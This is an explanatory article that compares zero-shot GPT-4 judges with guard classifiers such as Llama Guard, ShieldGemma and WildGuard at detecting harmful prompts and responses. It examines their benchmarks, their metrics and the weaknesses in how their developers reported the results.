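# How accurately zero-shot frontier models and small guard classifiers detect harmful content: the published comparisons

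## The two kinds of harm detector, the benchmarks and the scores

Harmful-content detection for AI chatbots is the automatic sorting of text into harmful and harmless. A company that runs a chatbot may check the user's message before the model answers it, the answer before the user reads it, or both. Researchers use the same detectors offline to count how often a model gives a dangerous answer. Harmful content includes hate speech, threats, sexual material, encouragement of self-harm, and instructions for weapons or crimes. What counts as harmful depends on the policy, the written list of unsafe categories that a detector applies. Developers mostly write their own policies.

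The published comparisons cover two kinds of detector, zero-shot judges and guard models. A zero-shot judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to classify text as harmful or not, with no training for the task. It is usually a frontier model, one of the most capable general models at the time of the test (GPT-4, in the early comparisons). A guard model is a smaller language model that its developers have fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples to classify text as safe or unsafe. The guard models in this section have between 1 and 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and anyone can download and run them.

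Either kind of detector can classify both prompt harmfulness (what the user asked) and response harmfulness (what the model answered). *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) argued for treating these as separate tasks, since users mostly ask for information and models mostly supply it. In its example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot recommends stealing one from a zoo, so the prompt is safe but the response is harmful. The reverse is more common in test data, where a harmful request is followed by a polite refusal.

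### How each detector reaches a verdict

To use a zero-shot judge, the operator writes a prompt that contains a policy and the text in question, and asks for a short answer. Published tests use quite different prompts. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 (version gpt-4-0125-preview) three questions about each exchange: whether an assistant should answer the request "according to reasonable AI assistant policies", whether the response answered or refused, and whether a response that did not refuse was harmful. Their prompt lists no categories, which left the definition of a reasonable policy to GPT-4. They also tried adding guidelines and step-by-step reasoning, but kept the bare version because it scored best overall. In *ShieldGemma*, Google's ShieldGemma Team (2024) used an older version, gpt-4-0613, with its own prompts. "Zero-shot GPT-4" therefore refers to different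 model versions and prompts in different papers, and a weak score may be partly due to the prompt.

A guard takes much the same input. The prompt for Llama Guard, the first in Meta's series, has four parts: the task (judge the user or judge the assistant), a numbered list of categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the output format. Inan and colleagues trained the model to output "safe" or "unsafe" as the first word and, after "unsafe", to give the codes of the violated categories on a second line. To make the verdict depend on the list in the prompt, they deleted the violated categories from the list in some training examples and changed the label to "safe". An operator can therefore swap in a different policy without retraining, though the guard may not apply it as well as the original.

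Having a fixed verdict word brings a further benefit. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and if the next token is the verdict, that probability can serve as a score. ShieldGemma, Google's guard, answers "Yes" or "No" to the question whether a text violates a principle, and its developers compute

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

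Suppose the model gives 0.30 to "Yes", 0.60 to "No" and 0.10 to all other tokens. The score is then 0.30 / 0.90, or 0.33. The full formula also has a constant that flattens the probabilities and another that pulls the score towards one half, but the team set both to have no effect in its main results. ShieldGemma checks one type of harm at a time, and the overall score is the highest of the separate scores.

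Anyone with a model's weights can get this probability. With a closed model, it depends on what the company's interface returns, which can change from one version to the next. Inan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 gave no probability, so they could compare it with Llama Guard only on yes-or-no verdicts. The ShieldGemma Team later obtained the log probability of the first token from gpt-4-0613 and turned it into a score. Some guards also appear in the tables with verdicts only. The ShieldGemma Team lists WildGuard this way, although its weights are public and a tester could take a probability from the yes-or-no slot in its output.

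### The guard families

Inan and colleagues built the original **Llama Guard** on Llama2-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model. They took opening questions from Anthropic's red-team data, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers, and generated new responses with an internal Llama model. Meta's own red team then labeled both the prompts and the responses. They used three quarters of the resulting 13,997 prompt-response pairs for training. The policy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The data covers these unevenly, with 3,915 prompts on criminal planning and 89 on self-harm.

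Llama Guard 2 has a new base model, Llama 3 8B. According to Rao and colleagues, its training data builds on the first version's and adds hard examples, made by altering existing prompts so that their labels flipped. Llama Guard 3 has versions with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* lists eight languages and 14 hazard categories for it, from a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium, while Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 1B* page lists 13 categories for the smaller model. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and also accepts images, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Meta made it by pruning a larger general model, Llama 4 Scout, and released it in April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* (2025).

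Google built **ShieldGemma** by fine-tuning its Gemma 2 models at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, mostly on synthetic data. The team generated 120,000 texts with language models, added 14,000 examples from an Anthropic dataset, and used an algorithm to pick 15,000 that were varied and hard to classify. Three human raters labelled each one. The team used 10,500 for training, to match the size of Llama Guard's training set, and the other 4,500 for testing. The models cover six types of harm (sexually explicit material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence, and obscenity), but the team reports results by type for only the first four because the other two had few test examples.

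**WildGuard.** Rao and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and two universities, trained Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 48,783 prompts alone and 37,976 prompts with responses. The total of 86,759 items is far more than either rival used, and covers 13 kinds of risk. About half of the synthetic prompts are adversarial, meaning they are worded to disguise the request, and many of those are benign. The model gives three verdicts at once: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. Much of the labelling came from GPT-4, so WildGuard was trained partly on the judgments of a model that its developers compare it with. When they checked 500 of GPT-4's labels against human annotators, the two agreed on 92% for prompt harm, 95% for refusal and 82% for response harm.

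### The benchmarks

Five benchmarks recur in the comparisons. Four are single datasets, and the fifth, GuardBench, is a collection of forty datasets that includes three of those four. The table gives GuardBench's version of those three and the WildGuard developers' counts for the fourth, WildGuardTest.

| Benchmark | What the detector judges | Items | Unsafe | Who labelled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
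| ToxicChat | Prompts from real users | 5,083 | 7% | Four researchers, after an automatic filter |
| OpenAI Moderation | Web text and model-written text | 1,680 | 31% | OpenAI's annotators |
| BeaverTails | Question and answer together | 11,088 | 55% | More than 70 crowdworkers |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | Synthetic prompts, many adversarial | 1,756 | 46% | Three annotators per item |
| WildGuardTest, responses | Responses to such prompts | 1,766 | 17% | Three annotators per item |

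*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the first messages that people typed into the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in the spring of 2023. Four labellers used a definition of offensive language from social media research. In a trial round of 720 messages, they agreed on 96.11% and found 7.22% toxic. To save labour, the researchers then ran Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer, over a first batch of 7,599 messages and accepted the 4,668 with the lowest scores as non-toxic without labelling them by hand. They estimated that the filter missed one toxic message in 48. The finished set has 10,166 messages, split randomly into training and test halves. Of these messages, 7.10% are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreaks (attempts to trick the chatbot into breaking its rules).

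That filter matters when comparing scores between papers. GuardBench uses the whole test half, while Rao and colleagues use only the 2,853 test messages that people labelled. Of those, 362 are harmful, which raises the unsafe share to almost 13%. Both versions must contain nearly the same harmful messages, but GuardBench also includes about 2,200 messages that a machine had already classified as harmless.

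Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) released the OpenAI Moderation set with the company's moderation classifier in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. The texts come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from language models. Most are neither requests to a chatbot nor answers from one, so testers have to treat them as one or the other. Rao and colleagues treat each text as a user's prompt, while the ShieldGemma Team treats it as a response to an empty prompt. The labels follow OpenAI's policy at the time and cover sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm, plus severe subcategories of the first three. There is no category for drugs, weapons or fraud, so a guard whose own policy forbids advice on those may flag such a text correctly by its own rules and have it counted as a false positive.

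*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took its questions mostly from the same Anthropic red-team data that Llama Guard's developers used, and generated the answers with Alpaca-7B, an early open model with little safety training. Its reported size of 333,963 question-answer pairs counts repeat annotations. It has 99,734 distinct pairs, with an average of 3.34 annotations each, and annotators agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label 81.68% of the time. They judged each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, so a harmful question counts as safe if the answer defuses it. A pair is unsafe if it carries risk in at least one category. GuardBench settles disagreements in its test portion by majority vote, with ties going to "safe".

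WildGuardTest is the test split of WildGuard's own synthetic data. GPT-4 wrote the plain requests, and an automated method rewrote some of them with jailbreak tactics mined from real conversations, producing 796 adversarial prompts. Three people labelled each item for WildGuard's three tasks. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect), was 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for response harm. Rao and colleagues took the majority label, then checked by hand every item where a GPT-4 classifier disagreed with it. Because agreement on response harm was only moderate, a gap of a point or two between detectors on that task is weak evidence that one is more accurate.

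For *GuardBench*, Bassani and Sanchez (2024) reviewed more than a hundred safety datasets and kept 35. They then built five of their own: four sets of prompts machine-translated into German, French, Italian and Spanish, and one set of generated answers to unsafe questions. They reduced every label to safe or unsafe because the datasets' categories do not map onto one another. They excluded social-media posts, jailbreak attacks, and datasets labelled by automated tools. They included ToxicChat as manually labelled, although Perspective API had sorted part of it. In 19 of the forty datasets every item is unsafe, so a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them, and they cannot measure false alarms.

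### The scores

Every score in this literature starts from four counts. Take 1,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector that flags 125 of them (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) |
| Benign (900) | 45 false positives (FP) | 855 true negatives (TN) |

From these come the four standard measures:

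- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 125 = 0.64
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 0.80
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 45 / 900 = 0.05
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.71

Precision is the share of flags that are right. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of harmful texts that the detector catches, and the miss rate is the share it misses, here 0.20. The false-positive rate is the share of benign texts that it wrongly flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Papers often multiply it by 100. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. It is nearly useless when harm is rare, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 0.90 here, close to this detector's 0.935.

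F1 excludes true negatives. It also falls as harmful texts become rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, so F1 scores on ToxicChat and BeaverTails are not directly comparable.

A detector that gives scores also needs a threshold, the score above which it flags a text. A lower threshold catches more harm and raises more false alarms. AU-PRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, sums up performance over all thresholds. To compute it, the tester ranks the texts from highest score to lowest, moves down the list, and records the precision P and recall R after each one:

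AU-PRC = sum over k of (R_k − R_(k−1)) × P_k

Suppose a detector ranks four texts from most to least likely to be harmful, and their true labels, in that order, are harmful, benign, harmful, benign. After the first text, recall is 0.5 and precision is 1. The second text adds no recall. After the third, recall is 1 and precision is 2/3. The area under the precision-recall curve is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives roughly the prevalence, which is the share of harmful texts in the set.

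Guard developers like AU-PRC because it doesn't require them to choose a threshold. Bassani and Sanchez rejected it for GuardBench. They found that it rewards precision at the expense of recall in binary tasks, and it can't be computed for closed models that return only a verdict. They report F1, or recall where a dataset has no safe items. The ShieldGemma Team reports AU-PRC along with optimal F1, the best F1 that any threshold achieves on the test data itself. Optimal F1 is a generous measure, because an operator has to set the threshold before seeing the traffic, and a model that returns only verdicts has no threshold to tune. The team's results list optimal F1 for some models and ordinary F1 for others in the same column.

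### Familiar and unfamiliar test items

A test is in-distribution for a guard when its items resemble the guard's training data in source, style and labelling rules, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Guards can score far lower on out-of-distribution tests. Lin and colleagues trained copies of the same small network, RoBERTa-base, on different datasets and tested each copy on ToxicChat. The copy trained on ToxicChat's training half scored an F1 of 72.1, while the copy trained on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, scored 28.4. Markov and colleagues found a similar gap at OpenAI. Their classifier's AU-PRC for self-harm on the company's real traffic was 0.063 after training on public data alone, and 0.621 after they added synthetic examples and labelled samples of that traffic.

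Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page carries a warning that each guard should do better on a dataset whose policy matches its own. For example, Llama Guard's guidelines count any reply to a suicidal message as unsafe unless it links to health resources, even if the reply is entirely supportive. Another dataset's annotators could easily call that reply harmless. To work around such mismatches in their overall scores on other people's benchmarks, Inan and colleagues counted a commercial classifier as having flagged a text if any of its categories fired, whether or not it was the category in the label. This accepts a flag raised for a different reason than the label's, but it doesn't correct for harms that the classifier's policy leaves out.

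Familiarity is most extreme when a guard was trained on the training split of the benchmark used to test it. MD-Judge, one of the guards in GuardBench, was trained on both BeaverTails and ToxicChat, and Bassani and Sanchez mark those results with an asterisk. Most cases are less clear-cut. WildGuard was not trained on WildGuardTest, but the same pipeline produced its training prompts and the test prompts. It was not trained on ToxicChat either, but its data includes conversations published by LMSYS, which hosted the Vicuna demo that ToxicChat came from. Llama Guard's training data and BeaverTails take their questions from the same source but have different answers and labels. A zero-shot judge has no task-specific training data that could overlap with a benchmark, although nobody outside the company can rule out that a closed model's general training included a public benchmark and its labels.

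## The WildGuard and ShieldGemma developers' own tests against GPT-4

The claim that a small guard can match GPT-4 comes mainly from two 2024 papers. Rao and colleagues found that WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, roughly equalled GPT-4 at detecting harmful prompts and responses. Google's team then reported in *ShieldGemma* that its guards scored higher than both WildGuard and GPT-4. Meta made similar comparisons for the first Llama Guard in 2023 and later for Llama Guard 3. In every case, the guard's developers ran the test and built much of the test data.

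The two GPT-4 versions named in the papers date from June 2023 and January 2024. Several generations of general models have come out since, so these results are too old to show which kind of detector to use today. They are still worth examining because much of the guards' lead comes from how the developers set up the comparison.

### WildGuard on prompts

Rao and colleagues compared detectors by F1 on their own WildGuardTest and five public sets of prompts. Two of the public sets were ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. The third was AegisSafetyTest, which has 359 hand-labelled prompts from *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA's guard project. The fourth was SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100 hand-written requests about grave harms such as child abuse and suicide. The fifth was 239 harmful requests from HarmBench, originally meant to test how well chatbots resist jailbreaks.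 They used the gpt-4-0125-preview version of GPT-4 throughout.

| Prompts (F1) | Benign / harmful | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | GPT-4 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 2,491 / 362 | 61.6 | 47.1 | 68.3 | 70.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,158 / 522 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 70.5 | 72.1 |
| AegisSafetyTest | 126 / 233 | 74.1 | 71.8 | 84.4 | 89.4 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0 / 100 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 100 | 99.5 |
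| HarmBench | 0 / 239 | 67.2 | 94.0 | 100 | 98.9 |
| **Average of the five** | | 74.4 | 77.0 | 84.6 | 86.1 |
| WildGuardTest, all | 946 / 810 | 56.0 | 70.9 | 87.9 | 88.9 |
| WildGuardTest, plain | 490 / 413 | 70.5 | 85.6 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 455 / 341 | 32.6 | 46.1 | 81.6 | 85.5 |

WildGuard's average lead over GPT-4 on the public sets is 1.5 points. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain no benign prompts, so they measure only how many harmful prompts a detector catches, and GPT-4 caught them all. WildGuard missed one in SimpleSafetyTests and, calculating from its F1 score, about five in HarmBench. Its lead comes from the other three sets, mainly AegisSafetyTest, where it is 5 points ahead. But WildGuard's training data includes 3,099 prompts from the training split of the same NVIDIA dataset that AegisSafetyTest belongs to, relabeled by GPT-4. Without AegisSafetyTest,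 the average lead is 0.6 points.

WildGuard beat GPT-4 by 1.0 point on WildGuardTest, entirely because of the adversarial prompts, since GPT-4 did better on the plain ones. (The paper's counts of plain and adversarial prompts add up to 57 fewer than its total.) WildGuard had trained on more than 30,000 adversarial prompts made with the same automatic rewriting method as the test prompts. When Rao and colleagues trained it without that data, its adversarial score fell to 77.1, below GPT-4's 81.6.

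The Llama Guard results show that one small guard's accuracy can't be generalised to the whole class. The first Llama Guard had an F1 of 67.2 on HarmBench, which means it flagged only about half of the requests. Llama Guard 2 was still 35 points behind GPT-4 on WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts. NVIDIA's two guards, which are further-trained copies of Llama Guard, came closer, each averaging 80.0 on the public sets. But Meta's two Llama Guard models both beat GPT-4 and WildGuard on the OpenAI Moderation benchmark.

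### WildGuard on responses

Rao and colleagues tested detection of harmful responses on four public sets and WildGuardTest. To save money, they used a random sample of 3,021 question-answer pairs from BeaverTails. SafeRLHF shares its questions with BeaverTails. XSTest-Resp is their own extension of XSTest, a set of questions, such as how to kill a Python process, that tests whether chatbots refuse too readily. The HarmBench set contains answers to HarmBench requests, many of them obtained with a jailbreak attack.

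| Responses (F1) | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | GPT-4 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 52.0 | 77.8 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 48.4 | 51.6 | 67.9 | 64.2 |
| BeaverTails | 67.1 | 71.8 | 86.1 (83.0 in the appendix) | 84.4 |
| XSTest-Resp | 82.0 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 94.7 |
| **Average of the four** | 62.4 | 73.0 | 82.0 | 82.4 |
| WildGuardTest, all | 50.5 | 66.5 | 77.3 | 75.4 |
| WildGuardTest, plain | 66.7 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 81.5 |
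| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 25.8 | 47.9 | 73.6 | 68.4 |

GPT-4's BeaverTails score is uncertain because the main results table gives 86.1, which puts it ahead of WildGuard, while the appendix gives 83.0, which puts it behind. The printed average of 82.0 matches the lower score; with 86.1, the average would be 82.9 and GPT-4 would lead on average too. However, Rao and colleagues write in the text that WildGuard beat GPT-4 on two of the four sets, which is consistent only with the higher score. The 86.1 may be a copying error, since it is also GPT-4's HarmBench score in the same row. Either way, the two detectors are within two points of each other on BeaverTails, and BeaverDam, a guard trained on that dataset, beat both with 89.9.

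On WildGuardTest, GPT-4 scores 1.9 points higher than WildGuard overall and 5.2 points higher on answers to adversarial prompts. The overall gap is too small to mean much, because the test set contains 299 harmful responses, and a recall of around 80% on that many has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The choice of base model matters as much as this gap. Rao and colleagues trained other 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on WildGuard's training data, and those models scored from 75.0 to 78.7 on the same test.

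GPT-4 was more clearly ahead of WildGuard at telling refusals from answers, scoring 92.4 against 88.6 on WildGuardTest and 98.1 against 92.8 on XSTest-Resp. Detecting refusals is a separate task from detecting harm, but people who measure a chatbot's safety often need to do both. Llama Guard and Llama Guard 2 don't label refusals, so Rao and colleagues counted a response as a refusal whenever these guards labeled it safe. The two guards scored 51.4 and 53.8 by this method.

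### Percent and percentage points

Rao and colleagues mix relative differences and percentage points when they report WildGuard's lead over GPT-4, so their percentages need care when quoted. They give the lead as 1.8% on the public prompt sets, 1.1% on WildGuardTest's prompts and 3.9% on the adversarial ones. The first two are relative differences. On the public sets, WildGuard scored 86.1 and GPT-4 scored 84.6, a gap of 1.5 points. The 3.9% is the gap in points between 85.5 and 81.6.

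Rao and colleagues give yet another headline number in the abstract of the NeurIPS proceedings version, where the largest improvement on prompts is 4.8%. This is the 3.9-point gain expressed as a percentage of 81.6. A reader of both versions could easily think that WildGuard had improved between them. Relative percentages also make the refusal results look larger. The reported 26.4% improvement over the only earlier open model built to detect refusals is a rise from 70.1 to 88.6, or 18.5 points.

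### GPT-4's part in building the test

To make WildGuardTest, Rao and colleagues defined 13 kinds of risk under four headings (privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses) and listed narrow topics by hand within each, such as body shaming. GPT-4 wrote harmful requests on those topics, benign requests that only look dangerous, such as a question about Captain Ahab's social security number, and harmless questions on sensitive subjects. The rewriting method then picked two to seven tactics at random from a pool of jailbreak tricks and worked them into both harmful and benign requests, so a detector can't score well by treating every convoluted prompt as an attack.

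Several language models answered each prompt, once with an added instruction to comply and once with one to refuse. The researchers held back about 1,700 of the resulting prompt-response pairs for testing. They recruited annotators through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants, and admitted only those who agreed with the researchers on at least 80% of a trial task. Annotators could answer "unsure", and the researchers dropped an item when no two annotators agreed.

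The annotators' instructions contain a detailed policy that covers hate, crime and sexual content, as well as false information, defamation, copyright violations and private information about people or organisations. GPT-4's bare prompt includes none of this. WildGuard's prompt doesn't list the harms either, but WildGuard had almost 87,000 labelled examples from which to learn what counts as harmful. Some of GPT-4's errors may therefore reflect differences in policy. However, GPT-4 scored worse overall when Rao and colleagues added guidelines.

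GPT-4 had several jobs in this project besides competing:

- **Training labels.** It labelled the model-written answers in the training data for all three tasks, and the researchers moved an item to another category when GPT-4's label didn't match the intended one. It also labelled the 9,491 training prompts that came from older hand-written datasets.
- **Test labels.** Its disagreements with the annotators decided which test items the researchers looked at again.
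- **Scoring.** In a separate trial of WildGuard as a live filter, it judged whether the chatbot had complied or refused.

WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained on tens of thousands of GPT-4's labels, so it should come close to GPT-4 on similar material. It sometimes scored higher. This is possible because human-written data and human test labels also played a part, and because training on many examples can average out random errors in GPT-4's labels.

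The review of test labels favoured GPT-4. Each label is a yes or a no, and the researchers rechecked only the items on which GPT-4 had disagreed with the annotators, so any label they changed then matched GPT-4's. Mistakes that GPT-4 and the annotators shared stayed in the set. WildGuard probably also gained a little, because it was trained using GPT-4, while a guard trained differently, such as Llama Guard, would not. Rao and colleagues don't report how many labels they changed, so nobody can estimate the size of the effect.

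GPT-4 also used the best of several prompts, chosen by their results across the evaluations, which amounts to tuning on the test data. But that prompt asks for one-word answers with no reasoning, and months of work on GPT-4's prompt, about the effort that went into WildGuard's data, might have produced better results. Overall, these choices don't obviously favour either side.

The filter trial is the part of the paper closest to real use. Rao and colleagues put guards in front of Tulu-2, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, and sent it 2,000 harmful and 250 benign adversarial prompts. Tulu-2 answered 79.8% of the harmful prompts with no filter, 53.1% with Llama Guard 2 and 2.4% with WildGuard. WildGuard raised the refusal rate on benign prompts only from zero to 0.4%. The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a dataset made with the same rewriting method as WildGuard's own adversarial data, so the 2.4%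 is close to a best case. The researchers used GPT-4 only to score the results, not as a filter, so we can't tell from this trial whether it would have stopped more harmful prompts.

### ShieldGemma's table

Google's team tested ShieldGemma on OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat, and 4,500 in-house examples split between prompts and responses. The table lists F1 and then AU-PRC, both multiplied by 100.

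| F1 / AU-PRC | In-house prompts | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | In-house responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82.5 / 88.7 | 81.2 / 88.7 | 70.4 / 77.8 | 74.3 / 80.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 82.8 / 89.4 | 82.1 / 90.7 | 69.4 / 78.2 | 75.3 / 81.7 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 83.0 / 88.3 | 80.5 / 88.6 | 72.9 / 81.1 | 75.8 / 80.6 |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 78.2 / 84.0 | 79.0 / 85.6 | 25.4 / 58.8 | – |
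| Llama Guard | – | 75.8 / 84.7 | 61.6 / 62.6 | – |
| Llama Guard 2 | – | 76.1 / – | 47.1 / – | – |
| WildGuard | 77.9 / – | 72.1 / – | 70.8 / – | 65.6 / – |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 / 84.7 | 70.5 / – | 68.3 / – | 71.3 / 74.9 |

In *ShieldGemma* the team sums up the public results by saying that the 9-billion-parameter model's F1 exceeds WildGuard's by 4.3% and GPT-4's by 6.4%. Both are differences in points, averaged over two benchmarks:

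- Against WildGuard: (82.1 − 72.1) = +10.0 on OpenAI Moderation, and (69.4 − 70.8) = −1.4 on ToxicChat. The average is +4.3.
- Against GPT-4: (82.1 − 70.5) = +11.6 on OpenAI Moderation, and (69.4 − 68.3) = +1.1 on ToxicChat. The average is +6.4.

The 9B model scored lower than WildGuard on the benchmark made of real chatbot prompts, but much higher on the one made mostly of web text. The smallest ShieldGemma did just as well as the 9B model by this average, and only the 27B model beat WildGuard on both benchmarks. The 9B model's lead rests on one benchmark out of two, which is weak evidence for a general ranking, and there are specific reasons to doubt the size of that lead.

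ShieldGemma's score is an optimal F1, calculated at the best threshold, while WildGuard's is an ordinary F1 on fixed yes-or-no verdicts. How much this raises ShieldGemma's score on OpenAI Moderation is unknown, but the choice of threshold can change F1 a lot. On NVIDIA's own test data, the original Llama Guard had an AU-PRC of 0.930 and a copy that Ghosh and colleagues trained further had 0.941, so the two ranked texts almost equally well. Their F1 scores were 0.62 and 0.85, and most of that gap must come from the original model's poorly placed threshold.

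### Where the GPT-4 scores came from

The ShieldGemma team lists gpt-4-0613 as its version of GPT-4, but GPT-4's F1 scores on the two public datasets, 70.5 and 68.3, can't have come from that version. They are identical to the scores the WildGuard paper had already published for gpt-4-0125-preview, a newer version tested with a different prompt. The F1 scores of all the other baselines on those datasets also match the WildGuard paper exactly.

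According to the caption, the baseline scores on public sets come from the *AEGIS* and Llama Guard papers. The Llama Guard paper does include the AU-PRC values for Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation API, but neither paper has a GPT-4 score on OpenAI Moderation or ToxicChat. The only GPT-4 figure in *AEGIS* is 89% accuracy on SimpleSafetyTests, taken from that benchmark's paper. *AEGIS* also reports Llama Guard's F1 on ToxicChat as 0.58, while the ShieldGemma table has 0.616, which is again the number from Rao and colleagues.

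By far the most likely explanation is that the team ran gpt-4-0613 only on its in-house data and copied the public F1 scores from the WildGuard paper. The table supports this, because it reports an AU-PRC for GPT-4 only on the in-house data, where the team had token probabilities. If so, readers who treat the public scores as a second, independent measurement of GPT-4 are counting one measurement twice.

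Copying also means that the detectors were tested under different conditions. On OpenAI Moderation, the team gave ShieldGemma OpenAI's own definition of each harm, which the labellers had also followed. GPT-4 was given only the question from Rao and colleagues, and WildGuard takes no policy in its prompt. This may explain part of the 10-point lead, but perhaps not much of it. When Inan and colleagues gave the first Llama Guard OpenAI's categories in place of its own, its AU-PRC on this benchmark rose only from 0.837 to 0.847. Adding a few worked examples for each category raised it to 0.872.

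The difference may put ShieldGemma at a disadvantage on ToxicChat. The copied scores cover only the hand-labelled messages. Google's team describes the benchmark as 10,000 examples, the size of the full dataset, but doesn't say which part it used. If it used the full dataset, ShieldGemma had thousands more harmless messages on which it could raise false alarms.

### Google's in-house data

The mix-up over versions doesn't affect the in-house columns, where both GPT-4 and ShieldGemma have tuned thresholds. The gap is smaller there, with ShieldGemma 9B leading GPT-4 by 1.8 points of F1 on prompts and 4.0 on responses, and by 4.7 and 6.8 points of AU-PRC, respectively.

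ShieldGemma should do best on these data because its training examples came from the same pool. The team calls the gap in the results for single types of harm "expected" and the comparison "less favorable for GPT-4", because ShieldGemma had trained on similar datasets and GPT-4 had no specific training.

GPT-4's results look much worse by type of harm than overall, partly because the team scored each type against everything else. A hateful text therefore counts as benign in the harassment test unless its label also includes harassment, and GPT-4 flagged 76% of the hate-speech examples as harassment. This is a real weakness for an operator who needs to know which rule a text breaks, but it makes no difference to one who blocks both kinds, for whom the overall F1 is the better guide.

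Of the results in these papers, WildGuard's scores on this data come closest to an outside check on the claim that it matches GPT-4. It trails GPT-4 by 3.1 points on prompts (77.9 vs. 81.0) and by 5.7 on responses (65.6 vs. 71.3). GPT-4 had a tuned threshold here and WildGuard didn't, which might explain the difference on prompts. GPT-4 was also the older gpt-4-0613. Still, WildGuard lost its small lead on prompts and fell further behind on responses when tested on data its developers hadn't made.

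### Meta's internal tests

Meta's comparisons with GPT-4 use only Meta's own test data. In the appendix of the first Llama Guard paper, Inan and colleagues compare Llama Guard, at a fixed threshold of 0.5, with GPT-4 on the quarter of their dataset that they kept out of training. They don't say which version of GPT-4 they used.

| Meta's test set, 2023 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
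| Prompts: Llama Guard | 0.880 | 0.864 | 0.872 |
| Prompts: GPT-4 | 0.717 | 0.947 | 0.816 |
| Responses: Llama Guard | 0.900 | 0.867 | 0.884 |
| Responses: GPT-4 | 0.813 | 0.788 | 0.801 |

On prompts, GPT-4 caught more of the harm than Llama Guard but had a lower F1 score because it raised more false alarms. If the quarter of the dataset used for testing has the same mix of safe and harmful prompts as the whole, GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 35% of the safe prompts and Llama Guard about 11%. Which is better on prompts depends on how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm. On responses, Llama Guard caught more of the harm and raised fewer false alarms.

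Inan and colleagues also give results for each category, where GPT-4's very low precision (0.039 on self-harm prompts, 0.052 on guns and 0.176 on drugs) seems to be an artefact of the calculation. Apparently each category's figure counts all of GPT-4's false alarms on safe prompts, whatever triggered them, while Llama Guard answered a separate question about each category. GPT-4 raised roughly 630 such false alarms. The test set has only about 26 self-harm prompts, all of which GPT-4 caught, and 26 correct flags out of 656 is a precision of 0.04. The same calculation reproduces the figures for guns and drugs.

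Meta repeated the comparison in 2024 for Llama Guard 3 and reported the results in the model card. This time GPT-4's prompt included the MLCommons hazard categories that Llama Guard 3 was trained on. Meta again didn't say which version of GPT-4 it used. On Meta's English test responses, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.939 and a false-positive rate of 4.0%, Llama Guard 2 had 0.877 and 8.1%, and GPT-4 had 0.805 and 15.2%.

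Meta doesn't report GPT-4's recall, but it can be estimated fairly closely from the other figures. Llama Guard 3's precision, recall and false-positive rate imply that about 43% of the test responses are harmful. GPT-4's F1 then implies a recall of about 81%, compared with 93% for Llama Guard 3. The GPT-4 estimate is close to the 79% that Inan and colleagues had measured on responses the year before. By Meta's labels, then, GPT-4 missed more harmful responses than Llama Guard 3 and wrongly flagged more harmless ones.

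The results were similar in seven other languages. GPT-4's F1 ranged from 0.688 in Thai to 0.795 in French, while Llama Guard 3's ranged from 0.834 in Thai to 0.943 in French. GPT-4 wrongly flagged between 12% and 21% of the safe texts, and Llama Guard 3 flagged at most 6%. Even Llama Guard 2 beat GPT-4 in all of these languages except Italian.

The widest gaps are in tests of tool use, where a chatbot runs web searches or executes code. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 52.5% of the safe search items and 90% of the safe code items, against 17.4% and 12.5% for Llama Guard 3. An error rate of 90% would make GPT-4 useless as a filter for code. But Meta had deliberately included safe examples close to the boundary of what it considers unsafe in the code training data. If the test items are similar, Llama Guard 3 was trained on this kind of borderline case, while GPT-4 had only a list of categories to go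 by. The test sets are internal to Meta, so outsiders can't check how borderline the items were or try a better prompt.

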